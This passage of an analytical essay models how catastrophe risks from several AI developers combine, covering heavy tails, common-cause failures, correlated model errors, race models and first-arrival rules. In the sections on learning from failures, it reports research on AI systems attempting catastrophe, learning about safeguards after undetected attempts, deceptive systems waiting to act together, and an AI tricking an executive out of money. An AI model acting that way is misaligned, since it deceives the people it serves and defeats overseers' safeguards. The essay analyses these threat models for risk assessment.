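### Very heavy tails

If the tail is heavy enough, the riskiest developer's share does not shrink to zero as the number of developers grows. The usual model is a power law, in which the chance that a hazard exceeds x is proportional to x^(−α). The tail index, α, is smaller for heavier tails. A hazard a hundred times as large is ten thousand times as rare if α is 2, but only ten times as rare if α is 1/2.

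Darling (1952), in *The influence of the maximum term in the addition*, worked out how the largest of many independent positive draws compares with their sum. For α between 0 and 1, the sum divided by the largest draw varies from one set of draws to another, however many draws there are, and its average approaches 1/(1 − α). When α is 0, the largest draw eventually accounts for almost the entire sum. Nguyen reports a later result by O'Brien that the largest draw's share of the sum tends to zero if and only if the distribution has a finite mean, which a power law has if α is above 1. Between these extremes, Nguyen proves that heavier tails give the largest draw a larger share of the sum.

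For α = 1/2, the total averages twice the largest hazard, but the riskiest developer's share averages more than half. To see how this can happen, suppose the riskiest developer has all of the hazard in one industry and a third of it in another. The totals are one and three times the largest hazard, which average two, while the shares average 67%. Godrèche and colleagues calculate an average share of about 63% for α = 1/2. They were studying the longest gap between random events, such as a random walk's returns to its starting point, and found that its share of the total time follows the same limiting distribution as Darling's.

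That average conceals a lot of variation. For any x of at least a half, the limiting distribution gives the largest share a probability of

(2/π) × √((1 − x)/x)

of exceeding x. The riskiest developer would therefore have a majority of the hazard in about 64% of industries and more than 90% of it in about 21%. In more than a third of industries, no developer would have a majority, even with a tail this heavy.

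### Why the theorem is weak evidence about ten companies

Darling's result describes what happens as the number of draws grows without limit, and the largest share of the total can be very different with only ten developers. Suppose the logarithm of each developer's hazard follows a bell curve, with one standard deviation multiplying the hazard by ten. This distribution has a finite mean, so the largest share must shrink toward zero as the number of developers grows. But in a typical set of ten developers, the largest hazard is about three and a half times the second largest and makes up about 64% of the total. With a million developers, the largest share would typically be around half a percent.

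The typical share for ten companies is thus almost the same as the 63% average for a power law with α = 1/2, although the two distributions have opposite limits as the number of companies grows. Finding one dominant company among ten would not show which distribution was right, or whether one company would still dominate if there were many more.

The speed at which quantities approach their limits also varies. For an exact power law with α = 1/2, the average ratio of the total to the largest hazard is 2n/(n + 1). With ten developers it is already 1.82, close to its limit of 2, so the small number of companies is not much of a problem here. Other quantities converge far more slowly. *On the Rate of Convergence of the Sum of the Sample Extremes* (Mijnheer, 1988) studied the sum of only the largest draws, which comes to behave like the sum of all of them, and found a "very poor rate of convergence"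 when the number of draws included grows slowly.

Even if the largest draw dominates the sum at one sample size, it may not dominate at every larger size. *Subsequential Version of Breiman's Conjecture* (Pavlenkov, 2026) constructs an artificial distribution in which the largest draw makes up almost the whole sum at certain sample sizes but not at the sizes between them, and this alternation continues however large the samples become.

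A power law with α below 1 also assumes that the hazard has no upper limit. If it has one, the mean is finite and the riskiest developer's share must fall toward zero as the number of developers grows. *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world* (Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky, 2010) shows that a capped power law can behave like either a heavy or a light tail, depending on how many draws would have exceeded the cap. Suppose α is 1/2, the smallest possible hazard is 0.001 and the cap is 10, equivalent to a probability of about 99.995%. Without the cap, one draw in a hundred would exceed 10. Among ten developers, usually none would, so the cap would hardly matter and the tail would look heavy. Among a thousand, about ten would, and sums of hazards would start to behave as they do for light tails.

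Ten companies are also too few to measure α reliably. Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky point out that any estimate must rely on a tiny fraction of the data, because only the largest values carry information about the tail. With ten developers, that means one or two companies, whose hazards are matters of judgment. The theorem also treats the hazards as independent draws, but real companies copy each other's methods and sometimes safety policies.

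Another result about heavy tails is more useful for a small industry because it holds for a fixed number of draws. In *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, Wierman imagines asking fifty students for their heights and Instagram follower counts. If the heights add up to an unusually large 300 feet, many of the students are probably a little over six feet tall. If the follower counts add up to 1,025,000, one student is probably a celebrity with about a million followers.

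The same reasoning applies if the total hazard of ten AI developers is much higher than anyone expected. With a heavy tail, the most likely explanation is one extremely dangerous company, whereas with a light tail it is more likely that several companies are all somewhat worse than they seemed. This result is also exact only in the limit as the total grows very large, and it still requires some idea of how heavy the tail is, but it does not require the number of companies to grow.

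## Allowing for failures with a common cause

The totals of 23.2% and 25.1% for the two invented industries assume that one developer's failure does not change the chance of another's. That is doubtful for real AI developers, who build similar models, train them on overlapping data and borrow each other's safety methods. A common cause is a fact or event that makes several developers fail together, such as a flaw in a method they all use. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events.

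### The range that holds under any dependence

Even without knowing how the failures are related, we can put limits on the total. It can't be lower than the riskiest developer's risk, because that developer's failure is enough for a catastrophe. It can't be higher than the sum of all the risks either, because the sum already includes every failure and counts a case twice if two developers fail in it. So

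p_max ≤ total risk ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ,

with 100% as the upper limit if the sum is larger than that. For the two industries (all the figures are illustrations), this gives:

| | Outlier industry | Even industry |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible total | 20% | 8% |
| Total if failures are independent | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| Highest possible total | 24% | 28% |

The total risk is lowest when the failures overlap completely. Of 100 equally likely futures for the outlier industry, developer A fails in 20, and each of the other four developers fails in one. If the other four fail only in futures where A also fails, they add nothing to the total, because A would have caused a catastrophe anyway. The total is highest when no two developers fail in the same future.

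If failures overlap completely, the totals are the same as under the weakest-link rule, so the outlier industry is again two and a half times as dangerous as the even one. The even industry was slightly more dangerous in the earlier calculation only because that calculation assumed failures were independent.

The independence assumption matters much more for the even industry, where the possible totals span 20 percentage points, than for the outlier industry, where they span four. It is also fairly pessimistic when risks are low. Two unlikely failures rarely coincide by chance, so the total under independence is close to the maximum. Dependence can therefore lower the total a lot but raise it only a little.

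### Five developers with a shared flaw

Most real cases probably lie between independence and complete overlap. Suppose five developers each have a risk of 10%, which is a cumulative hazard of 0.105. Part of each hazard is private to that developer, and the rest comes from a common cause that makes all five fail at once. The total hazard then includes every private part but counts the common part only once.

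If half of each hazard is common, there are five private parts of 0.053 and one common part of 0.053. They add up to 0.316, or a total risk of 27%. The table also gives the total if one of the five developers closed down:

| Common part of each hazard | Total risk | Total risk with one developer fewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 34% |
| Half | 27% | 23% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the total equals the highest individual risk, so the equality reading of the slogan is exactly true. But closing any one developer wouldn't reduce the total, because the same flaw would still cause a catastrophe at the other four. The fact that the total equals the highest individual risk therefore doesn't show that the riskiest developer is the cause.

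With complete overlap, closing the riskiest developer lowers the total risk to that of the second-riskiest developer. In the outlier industry, the total would fall from 20% to 1%, so developer A would be responsible for nearly all of the danger. In the even industry, the total would fall only from 8% to 5%.

When developers' failures have a common cause, a developer's share of the summed hazards no longer gives the chance that it caused the catastrophe. In the last row of the table, the five hazards add up to 0.527, but the true total is 0.105. One solution is to list the common cause as a separate source of risk. If half of each developer's hazard comes from a shared flaw, the flaw and the five developers are six equal sources, so fixing the flaw would reduce the total as much as shutting down one developer. If 80% of each hazard came from the flaw, fixing it would reduce the total as much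 as shutting down four.

The same method works for unequal developers if we assume that any common cause strong enough to make a safer developer fail would also make the riskiest one fail. Only about 15% of each hazard then needs to be common for the outlier industry to become more dangerous than the even one. If half is common, the total risk is 21.6% for the outlier industry and 17.0% for the even one.

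### How reliability engineers estimate the shared part

Engineers call this way of splitting failures the beta-factor model. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* attributes a fraction β of a component's failure rate to common causes, such as vibration or poor maintenance, and the remaining 1 − β to the component's own random faults. The three rows for the five developers correspond to a β of 0, 0.5 and 1. When failure data are scarce, engineers can estimate β by scoring a checklist about the equipment's design and operation.

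The nuclear industry has led the work on common-cause failures. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline to the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, and explain that common causes matter because they can cancel the benefit of backups. If a plant needs only one of two pumps and each has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of losing both is 1% when the failures are independent and 10% when they always coincide.

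A common cause makes the plant up to ten times as dangerous, but it made the industry of five developers safer. The plant is in trouble only if both pumps fail, whereas one developer's failure is enough for a catastrophe, so a second failure in the same future does no further harm. If a catastrophe required at least two developers to lose control, the AI industry would resemble the plant, and complete overlap between failures would raise the total risk from 0.8% to 1% in the outlier industry and from 2.8% to 5% in the even one.

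The lower totals also depend on holding each developer's risk fixed. Discovering a flaw in a method that every company uses would probably raise each company's estimated risk. If the estimates rose from 10% to 45%, the total would be 45% even with complete overlap, which is higher than the roughly 41% total for five independent risks of 10%.

The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause affects every component. Nuclear analysts mostly use more flexible models that also allow for causes affecting only some components. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2026) explains one of these, the alpha-factor model, in which each alpha is the fraction of failure events in which a given number of components fail together. This model would suit a flaw that only some AI companies share. With the five developers at 10% each, if the common half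 of the hazard affected only three of them and the other two failed independently, the total risk would be 34% instead of 27%.

For one group of motor-driven pumps, Ma and colleagues give an alpha of about 1.1% for two pumps failing together. The figure is 1.5% for failures caused by design, 1.9% for those caused by human error and 3.5% for those caused by the environment, such as fire or debris. AI developers might have much more in common than these pumps do, since every developer that uses a flawed training method inherits the same design error. But Ma and colleagues also report a belief that equipment in separate reactor units is usually less closely linked than equipment within one unit, and separate companies may be more like separate units.

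Even nuclear analysts are running short of data. American plants had about 33 common-cause events a year between 1997 and 2001 but only about three a year between 2017 and 2020, which makes the alphas harder to estimate. For AI developers, any value of β is a judgment, as are their hazard rates.

### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Several developers can fail for the same reason without any single event linking their failures. Carlsmith points out that the safety of different AI systems can be correlated even if their developers never coordinate, because they all face the same technical problem. If it is easy to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, most companies will probably succeed, and if it is very hard, most will fail.

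Suppose there is some chance that the technology is dangerous, and that otherwise every developer is perfectly safe. If the technology is dangerous, the developers fail independently. Each row below gives every developer an overall risk of 10%, again as an illustration:

| Chance that the technology is dangerous | Each developer's risk if it is | Total with five developers | Total with ten developers |
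|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 50% | 20% | 34% | 45% |
| 20% | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

The total risk can never exceed the chance that the technology is dangerous, however many developers there are. Doubling the number of developers makes a large difference in the first two rows but almost none in the last two, because there five developers are already nearly certain to produce at least one failure if the technology is dangerous.

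This helps interpret Carlsmith's argument that more actors mean more risk. He assumes that correlation does not make systems safe by default, so safety still requires some caution and responsibility. The argument is weaker if the problem is so hard that even careful developers would fail, because the first few developers would then be enough to cause the catastrophe.

Researchers disagree about how similar advanced AI systems will be. Hubinger (2020), in *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, expects that either nearly all of them will pursue their intended goals or nearly all will not. Rohin Shah objected in the comments that systems may share algorithms but differ in their fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to particular tasks. Shah thought this training would significantly affect a system's goals. Hubinger replied that it matters only up to a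 point, since a sufficiently general system can already do the tasks, and adapting it to one of them should not change what it is trying to achieve.

### Evidence that AI models make the same mistakes

Researchers can measure whether models from different companies make the same ordinary mistakes, though not whether AI catastrophes are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

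Models agreed on more of their mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same architecture (the basic design of the network). More accurate models also agreed on more of their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. If the same is true of dangerous failures, the companies at the frontier would be the most likely to fail together.

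More recent models fit this pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (0 means no relationship and 1 means they always erred together). They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The average correlation was 0.42 among frontier models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models, so having different makers didn't help much.

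The reason for this is unclear. The correlation between frontier models hardly changed on that dataset when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult weaker models found each question. They also tested one form of training by reward on three smaller models, and the correlation fell slightly. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback, and similar architectures as possible causes. Spiro compared forecasts by GPT-4o and older Claude and Gemini models on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. That figure may overstate the similarity, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two models that gave unrelated forecasts close to 50% would still have highly correlated errors.

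Smaller models also share errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates, with no clear difference between pairs from the same family and pairs from different families.

But there are exceptions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses deviated from what they should have been on 62 tasks. The deviations had an average correlation of 0.90 within one cluster of models, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, which deviated least.

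Models can also make strongly correlated errors but rarely all fail together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, which was worse than the best single model. But at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions.

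Suppose two developers each have a 10% risk and their failures have a correlation of 0.56. The chance that both fail is then about 6%, and the total risk is about 14%, compared with 19% if their failures were independent and 10% if they always failed together. With more than two developers, the correlations between pairs are not enough to determine the total, which also depends on whether failures affect the whole group together or only some of its members.

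Wrong answers in a test are a poor predictor of whether a company will lose control of a model, which also depends on the company's security, staff and decisions. They are more relevant when developers use AI models to supervise other AI models. If the supervising models make the same mistakes, several companies could miss the same dangerous behaviour, and a company that used a competitor's model as a second check would gain less protection than it expected.

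### Learning from failures that people survive

A failure at one developer can also make the others safer, if it is visible and people survive it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar effect for a single developer running many AI systems. It rejects the formula for independent failures partly because a developer who sees an AI system try to cause a catastrophe and fail will probably guard against further attempts.

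In their simplest example, the developer withdraws all of its systems as soon as it catches one competent attempt. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches any. If attempts continue until one of these things happens, and each is independent of the others, the probability of catastrophe is

P(succeeds)/[P(caught) + P(succeeds)].

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and an 18% chance of discovery, the chance of a success before any discovery is 10%. If the developer never responded, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be 33%. Clymer and colleagues caution that the attempts would not be independent, since a system that fails without being noticed may learn about the safeguards and do better next time.

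The same reasoning applies to several developers if they hear about each other's near misses and act on them. Suppose five developers go through a dangerous period one after another. Each has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a 40% chance of a visible near miss and a 50% chance that nothing happens. If a near miss makes all the later developers safe, the second developer is in danger only half the time, the third only a quarter of the time, and so on. The total risk of catastrophe is then 19%, compared with 41% if they learn nothing from near misses. If a near miss only halves the later developers' risk, the total is 31%.

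A common cause could make this kind of learning more or less useful. When one company discovers a flaw in a method that others use, they can all fix it, so they learn more than they would from a mistake peculiar to that company. But the companies need time to respond. Clymer and colleagues warn that AI systems that misbehave at the same time are more likely to succeed, because developers can't tighten safeguards between attempts.

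Hubinger thinks similar systems could make such a simultaneous failure more likely. If deceptive AI systems had the same goals, they could all wait for a good opportunity, and there might be no earlier failure to learn from. Shah expected smaller deceptions to come first, such as an AI system tricking a chief executive into handing over the company's money. Another commenter argued that systems might become good at deception and at judging their own chances before they could take over, in which case the first serious attempt would probably succeed.

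Even a clear warning might not change what companies do. Hubinger expects many organisations to copy methods that others have already shown to be unsafe.

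## Allowing for capability, exposure and order of arrival

Developer A's 20% risk in the outlier industry covers everything that has to happen before A causes a catastrophe, including building a system capable of causing one. Few people could estimate that figure directly. It is easier to estimate the risk per dangerous system, which is the chance that a company would cause a catastrophe with a dangerous system if it had one. The risk per developer also depends on whether the company builds such a system and how many times it runs the risk.

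### The chance of building a dangerous system

Suppose 20% is only A's risk per dangerous system, and A has a one-in-ten chance of building one during the period. A's risk as a developer is then 0.1 × 20%, or 2%. If the other four developers keep their risks of 1%, adding the hazards gives a total of about 5.9% instead of 23.2%, and A's hazard share falls from 85% to about a third. (All figures for the invented developers are again illustrations.)

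A is still the riskiest developer, but most of the hazard now comes from the other four. A would account for half the hazard if its chance of building a dangerous system were about one in five. If that chance were less than one in twenty, A would be safer than any of its competitors.

Only differences between developers affect the share much. If the other four also had a one-in-ten chance of building a dangerous system, the total risk would fall to 2.4%, but A's share would be about 83%, almost the same as before.

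A company's chance of reaching a given capability also depends on the length of the period. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. A company seven months behind probably won't match the leader's newest capability within a month, but it may well do so within two years. A one-in-ten chance therefore fits a short period, or a company likely to drop out, better than a persistent follower over a decade.

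The danger may also rise gradually instead of starting at a threshold. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models development from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries the AI Futures Project's 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, which takes only the last three months. A developer that stopped halfway up the scale would face a cumulative hazard of about 0.35 instead of 1.39, which lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 29%. The 29% excludes any danger from continuing to use the model it already had.

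### How often a developer runs the risk

A careful developer can be more dangerous than a careless one if it deploys far more systems. Suppose a careless developer makes two deployments with a 1% risk each, and a careful one makes thirty with a 0.2% risk each. If the deployments fail independently, the careless developer's total risk is 1 − 0.99², or 2.0%, and the careful developer's is 1 − 0.998³⁰, or 5.8%. The careful developer's total risk is nearly three times as high, even though its risk per deployment is only a fifth of the careless developer's. The totals would be equal if the careful developer made only about ten deployments.

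Carlsmith makes the same point about the whole industry, where one deployment may add little risk but small risks accumulate over time and across many companies. A company that considers each deployment separately may therefore find every one acceptable while the total risk keeps rising.

Here too, deployments are unlikely to fail independently, because thirty copies of one model have the same training and therefore share many flaws. If all of a developer's deployments always failed together, the careful developer's risk would be only 0.2% and the careless one's would be 1%. Extra deployments add the most risk when each brings something new, such as a different model or access to more sensitive equipment.

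Releases are also an incomplete measure of exposure. Carlsmith points out that a system might break out of its training environment and gain influence before anyone decides to deploy it. Gan's model has two kinds of hazard for this reason. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use and builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model with properties nobody knows yet and builds up with each gain in capability. A company that trains ever stronger models in secret may have little public exposure but a large step hazard.

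### Whether reckless developers fall behind

The capability adjustment would reduce the riskiest developer's share if careless companies were usually less capable, and there are some reasons to expect this. Carlsmith notes that social responsibility tends to go with access to talent and resources, and Amodei's account of why recruits choose one AI company over another is consistent with this. Safety failures can also be expensive. Carlsmith cites an estimate of about $20 billion in direct costs to Boeing from the crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft, plus tens of billions in cancelled orders. DeepSeek and Mistral, which both received failing grades for safety, are outside the United States, and all the frontier models since 2023 have come from the United States.

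But safety work also competes with capability work for staff and computing power. Carlsmith warns that the least cautious companies might therefore advance fastest and end up with the most powerful systems.

*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that cutting corners often helps a company compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's management knew about flaws in the 737 MAX's flight control system and downplayed them, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies are still giants in very competitive industries. For AI, the supplement cites a July 2025 headline about xAI winning a US Department of Defense contract while a version of its Grok chatbot was still identifying as Adolf Hitler.

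These cases show that a reckless company can stay near the front, so recklessness doesn't always make a company harmless. They are weaker evidence that recklessness helps, because Volkswagen and Boeing were already giants when they cut these corners, and a list of well-known survivors leaves out any companies that cut corners and failed.

The supplement also argues that the more cautious AI companies are still reckless, and that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. If so, every developer's risk per dangerous system is close to 100%. The riskiest developer is then the one most likely to build superintelligence, and that could easily be one of the more careful companies.

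### When only the first developer matters

A reckless company that is seven months behind can still cause a catastrophe seven months later, unless the leader has changed the situation by then. The first-arrival rule assumes that the leader always does. Only the first developer to reach the dangerous capability matters, so the total risk is an average of the developers' risks, weighted by their chances of being first:

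total risk = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

Here pᵢ is the risk if developer i arrives first, and wᵢ is the chance that it does. The weights add up to the chance that any developer arrives, which is 1 if arrival is certain.

If the five developers in each invented industry have equal chances of being first, the total is 4.8% in the outlier industry and 5.6% in the even one. These are the same totals as for an attacker who picks a model at random, because both calculations take a simple average. The table shows what happens when A's chance changes and the other four split the rest equally:

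| A's chance of being first | Outlier industry: total | A's part of the total | Even industry: total | A's part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0% | 51% | 5.2% | 8% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 83% | 5.6% | 29% |
| 60% | 12.4% | 97% | 6.8% | 71% |
| 100% | 20% | 100% | 8% | 100% |

A accounts for most of the risk in the outlier industry even with a 5% chance of being first, but in the even industry only if that chance is more than about 38%. The outlier industry is the more dangerous of the two when A's chance of being first exceeds 25%. If A is certain to be first, the totals are the same as under the weakest-link rule.

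Under this rule, a new developer can also lower the total risk, which is impossible when hazards add. If a sixth developer with a 1% risk joined the outlier industry and all six had an equal chance of arriving first, the total would fall from 4.8% to 4.2%, because the newcomer might arrive before A.

### A race in which cutting safety buys speed

The weights and the risks may be connected, since a developer can improve its chance of being first by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race with this trade-off. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI is a success with probability s and a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's level of safety, whatever levels the other teams chose.

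A reckless team can beat a much more capable one in this race. A team with a capability of 1.0 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.1, while a team with half the capability and a safety level of 0.2 scores 0.3 and wins. The risk of disaster is then 80%, when it would have been 10% if the more capable team had won.

But the most capable team wins when every team chooses the safety level that serves it best, knowing its own capability but not its rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues draw each capability at random between zero and an upper limit μ. They also give the teams a level of enmity e, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. With n teams, a team of capability x chooses a safety level of

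x/(en − e + 1),

or 1 if this is larger than 1. For five teams with full enmity, this is x/5. A team with a capability of 2 chooses a safety level of 0.4 and scores 1.6, while a team with a capability of 1 chooses 0.2 and scores 0.8. The stronger team can afford more safety and still win.

The winner is therefore also the safest team, and the total risk equals the lowest individual risk, the opposite of what the slogan implies. The race is still very dangerous, because competition makes even the winner cut safety. With five teams, full enmity and μ = 2.5, the risk of disaster averages 58%. It is 50% if the teams don't even know their own capabilities and 60% if they all know everyone's.

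The result depends on the teams having identical preferences. A company that cared less than its rivals about a disaster could choose a much lower safety level than its capability would predict, and win. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms also divide their resources between safety and speed, so a firm's chance of arriving first is again tied to its risk.

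### What the first system would have to settle

If the first dangerous system causes an irreversible catastrophe, the order of later arrivals no longer matters. The first-arrival rule is harder to defend if the first system is safe, because the rule then holds only if that system, or the company that owns it, prevents every later catastrophe, either by stopping other developers or by protecting the world from what they build.

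That would take an enormous advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how AI that helps to build better AI could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which one country reaches superintelligence very quickly and gains a decisive advantage over its rivals. But the paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and others who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the benefits of winning such a race may be smaller than its supporters think.

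Epoch AI measures gaps of four to seven months, which leave the leader little time to settle the outcome before its followers catch up. To do so, it would have to become much more powerful within those months or slow its followers down. It would also have to be willing to use its power this way, and its government would have to let it.

A large prize for arriving first isn't enough to justify the rule. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assumes that firms see enormous value in being first. But a company could win most of the market and still be unable to prevent an accident at the company in second place. Gan treats the prize and the danger separately. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning the prize, to 55% for one with a year's lead over two rivals that are level with each other. But a catastrophe at any of the three destroys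 what all of them stood to gain. Gan does assume that the danger ends once the takeoff is complete, for example because an AI that is still under control can help align its successors.

A lagging developer could also be harmless even if nobody stops it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms, with the risk of disaster depending only on how far the more capable firm has gone beyond what current safety knowledge can handle, so the other firm adds no risk unless it takes the lead. This assumption would be reasonable for a danger that comes only from capabilities nobody has handled before, since the follower repeats steps that the leader has already survived. It would be less reasonable if the follower is careless, because the leader may have survived those steps only by taking precautions that the follower skips.

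An analyst who is unsure whether the first arrival would settle everything can average the totals from the two rules. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it would, with all five developers equally likely to be first. Otherwise, every developer eventually arrives and the hazards add. The total is then 14.0% in the outlier industry and 15.3% in the even one. Both are about three times the first-arrival totals, so even moderate doubt that the first arrival would settle everything raises the estimate substantially.

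### Three developers who might build superintelligence

A 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong applied the first-arrival rule to much higher risks. The post *marginal risk is bs* objected to judging a developer by its marginal risk, the risk it adds given what other developers are already doing. It argued that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total.

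A commenter answered with an example. Three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building superintelligence and a 10% chance of aligning it well enough that it doesn't kill everyone. They are about equally likely to be first. The first superintelligence decides the outcome, because an aligned one would prevent misaligned ones from arising later.

The chance that at least one of the three developers builds superintelligence is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The first superintelligence is misaligned in 90% of those cases, so the total risk is 89.3%. With two developers, the same calculation gives 0.96 × 0.9, or 86.4%.

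If any misaligned arrival is fatal instead, each developer has a risk of 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, and the product law gives the total. The last two columns repeat both calculations for developers with a 90% chance of alignment:

| Number of developers | 10% aligned: first arrival | 10% aligned: any misaligned arrival | 90% aligned: first arrival | 90% aligned: any misaligned arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
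| One | 72.0% | 72.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Two | 86.4% | 92.2% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Three | 89.3% | 97.8% | 9.9% | 22.1% |

In the commenter's example, the third developer adds 2.9 percentage points to the total risk under the first-arrival rule and 5.6 if any misaligned arrival is fatal. Both are far below a third of the total, so the first-arrival rule isn't the main reason the marginal risk is small. With risks this high, the other two developers would usually cause the catastrophe anyway. The post's author accepted the criticism and added a footnote that compares the situation to drawing two aces when one is enough.

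The choice of rule matters more when alignment is likely. With a 90% chance of alignment, the third developer adds only 0.3 percentage points to total risk under the first-arrival rule, but 6.8 if any misaligned arrival is fatal. Under the first-arrival rule, extra developers only make it more likely that somebody builds superintelligence, so total risk never exceeds 10%. If any misaligned arrival is fatal, each developer adds another chance of failure.

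Treating the three developers' 80% chances as independent is questionable, because all three chances depend largely on whether current methods can produce superintelligence at all. If the developers all succeeded or all failed together, the risk under first arrival would be 72% whether there were one developer or three. According to the post's footnote, more developers may also intensify competition and encourage risk-taking, which would raise each developer's individual risk.

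### Experiments that draw the risk only for the winner

Recent experiments on AI races include a version of the first-arrival rule. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired people as competing companies. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front when the race ended won 100 points.

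Only a player who won or tied risked a setback. The probability was the fraction of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser kept all earlier earnings, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

Suppose a race in the 60% version lasts nine rounds, and the winner chooses Unsafe six times and the loser three times. The winner has a 40% risk of a setback. The loser has built up a 20% risk, but it never applies. If both risks counted and were independent, the chance of at least one setback would be 52%.

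Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 participants and found no significant difference in Unsafe choices between the 60% and 90% versions, the comparison they had planned. In further, unplanned analyses, players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it more often after falling behind. The design may contribute to the effect of falling behind, because taking risks can't make things worse for a player who already expects to lose. A real company in second place would have more reason for caution if its own accident could still destroy it.

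Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, but this follows from the rules. Both players have the same number of turns and Unsafe moves them further, so whoever chooses it more often must win. The experiment therefore can't show whether reckless companies overtake careful ones in reality, where companies also differ in talent and computing power.

A setback in the experiment also harms only the player who suffers it. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they studied private risk, not harm to others or society. They examined how competition affects risk-taking but did not estimate how several companies' chances of causing a shared catastrophe combine.

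In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of race with groups of two to five language models. Different models responded differently to larger groups. Some models recalled the rules well but were poor at tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs, so their choices are weak evidence of a considered attitude to safety. In groups of three to five, as in pairs, only the leader or tied leaders could face a setback, so players behind the leader could build up any amount of risk without adding to the chance of a setback, however many of them there were.

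## Estimating how unequal developers' risks are

Nobody has measured any AI developer's probability of causing a catastrophe, and the developers don't publish estimates. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve companies' published safety plans in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. No company gave a probability for any of the dangerous scenarios it described, and all twelve scored below 25% on how well they defined the amount of risk they would accept.

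The riskiest developer's hazard share is somewhat easier to estimate than the total risk, because it depends only on how the developers' hazards compare. People who disagree about the total risk can still agree that one company is, say, five times as dangerous as another. Published estimates of the total vary widely, partly because they concern different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who on average gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years. It also cites a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

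Even the comparison has to rely on indirect evidence, mostly grades that outside reviewers give companies for their safety practices.

### What the safety grades measure

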